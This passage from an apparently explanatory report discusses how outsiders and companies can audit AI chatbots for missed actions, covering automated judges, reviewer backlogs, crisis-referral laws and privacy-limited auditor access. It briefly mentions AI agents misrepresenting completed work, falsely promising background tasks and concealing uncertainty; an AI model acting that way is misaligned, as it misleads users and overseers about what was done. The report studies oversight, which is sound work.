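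The method did worst on the behaviours closest to missed actions. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as most relevant to agents, including misrepresenting completed work and promising to do tasks in the background. Errors in these six were about 37 times larger than in the others. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat lacks the long, tool-using sessions in which such failures occur. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

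Companies rarely release a model's raw reasoning, which also makes review harder for outsiders. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the automated judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a similarly small overall change, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Detecting a missing hand-over should depend less on the reasoning, if the outsider can see the tool calls.

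Public data therefore lets outsiders run a rough check on ordinary chat and compare models from different companies. Only OpenAI could measure how accurate the check was, because only it had the private rates. Sheahan and Carroll propose that companies help create newer public collections, with users' consent, and test them against private traffic in the same way. For the bank's assistant, such a collection would need customers with disputed payments and a working hand-over tool, and a general chat collection is unlikely to have either.

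### More flags than people can read

Permission to read sessions is of little use if there are too few reviewers. If the bank's judge flags 1,252 sessions a month and its staff can read 1,000, the backlog grows by 252 a month. After six months, 1,512 sessions will be waiting, and a newly flagged one will wait about six weeks, by which time a thief may have emptied the account.

The bank can estimate how many of the 1,252 flags are real misses, to within about 40, by reading a random 400 of them. Cases where customers may still be losing money need a separate queue, with the most urgent first, and the bank should keep that queue out of the estimate.

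Human review is much harder for a large chatbot. OpenAI's estimate of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania amounts to 560,000 people a week, according to Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), republished from the British newspaper The Observer. If each reviewer could read 250 conversations a week, reading one from each of those users would take 2,240 reviewers. False alarms would add to the work. OpenAI will have to rely on automated judges for most of these conversations and use human readers mainly to check the judges and handle the most serious cases.

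### What a count of referrals leaves out

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse information about how those systems perform after release. This duty could include missed actions, but the article does not specifically require providers to measure a miss rate. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an ordinary support assistant may fall outside it.

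California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count cannot show how many referrals a chatbot missed. Suppose 1,000 users of one chatbot need a referral and 900 get one, while 10,000 users of another need one and 5,000 get one. The second reports more than five times as many referrals, yet it misses half of the users who need one, while the first misses a tenth.

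A rise in the count is just as hard to interpret, because the operator may have started showing a helpline to anyone who mentions a bad day. A regulator would also need to know how many conversations needed a referral and what share of the referrals were unnecessary.

The count can still help detect failures. If referrals suddenly fall by 80% while the number of users stays the same, something has probably broken, as happened with the thyroid reminders at the Boston hospital.

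Adam's Law, a newer California law signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. According to the L.A. Times, the law sets requirements for crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks, and OpenAI endorsed it. The referral requirement gives auditors an expected action to test for, but they still have to find the conversations where the chatbot should have made a referral and didn't.

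A count of referrals can also leave out cases that people reviewed and chose not to refer. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a user's conversations about gun violence in June 2025. About a dozen employees examined them, and some thought the company should tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account, but its leaders decided not to contact the police because the case did not meet their standard of "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Police later identified the user as the suspect in a February 2026 school shooting that killed eight people.

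In a count of police referrals, that case would look the same as one that nobody had flagged. A report that listed cases reviewed but not referred would at least have included it. An independent reviewer would have to judge whether the decision was a miss from the information the employees had in June, not from the later attack, and then consider separately whether the standard was too strict. OpenAI says it also has to weigh users' privacy and the distress that police contact could cause when there is no strong evidence of a threat.

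### Should outsiders have access?

The main argument for outside access is that companies currently choose the rules, the sample and the figures they publish. OpenAI has an eight-person council of advisers on wellbeing, but Pulitzer Center reports that its members do not know how the company arrived at its estimate of users with signs of psychosis or mania. If the company's own advisers cannot check how many cases called for action, the public has little chance of checking in how many of them the model failed to act.

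Company records could also settle disputes that outside tests cannot. OpenAI has questioned whether parental controls were active on each account that Common Sense Media used to test ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI's records should show whether they were. Tom Siegel, who runs the Common Sense Media institute that did the testing, hopes OpenAI will share data with outside researchers. The AI industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, partly funds his institute, although OpenAI had no say over the findings.

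Preparing for outside review can also improve a company's own review. Anthropic found the last of its four security incidents because preparing transcripts for METR exposed a gap in its search.

Privacy is the strongest reason against giving outsiders direct access. Users who let a company learn from their chats have not necessarily agreed to let researchers or officials read them, and each extra copy adds to the risk of a leak. Some people might stop telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if they expected a stranger to read the conversation, and the chatbot then could not direct them to help. Outsiders may also misunderstand how a product works and count a reasonable decision as a miss.

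These objections apply mostly to handing over the conversations. A company can instead let auditors read a sample on its premises, under the same confidentiality rules as its staff, and take away only their verdicts and counts. A few more people will still read customers' conversations, so the company should tell customers.

Such a visit achieves little if the company also decides what the auditors may examine. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms, allowed only a few days in its offices and limited the review to about the week of the breach. The review therefore left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that period.

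For an audit of missed actions, the outsiders should choose the dates and draw the sample themselves, and the company should tell them how many sessions it excluded and why. At the bank, the outsiders could read 600 marked and 1,000 unmarked sessions without any conversation leaving the building, apply the published rule for disputed payments, and report the miss rate with its range of uncertainty.
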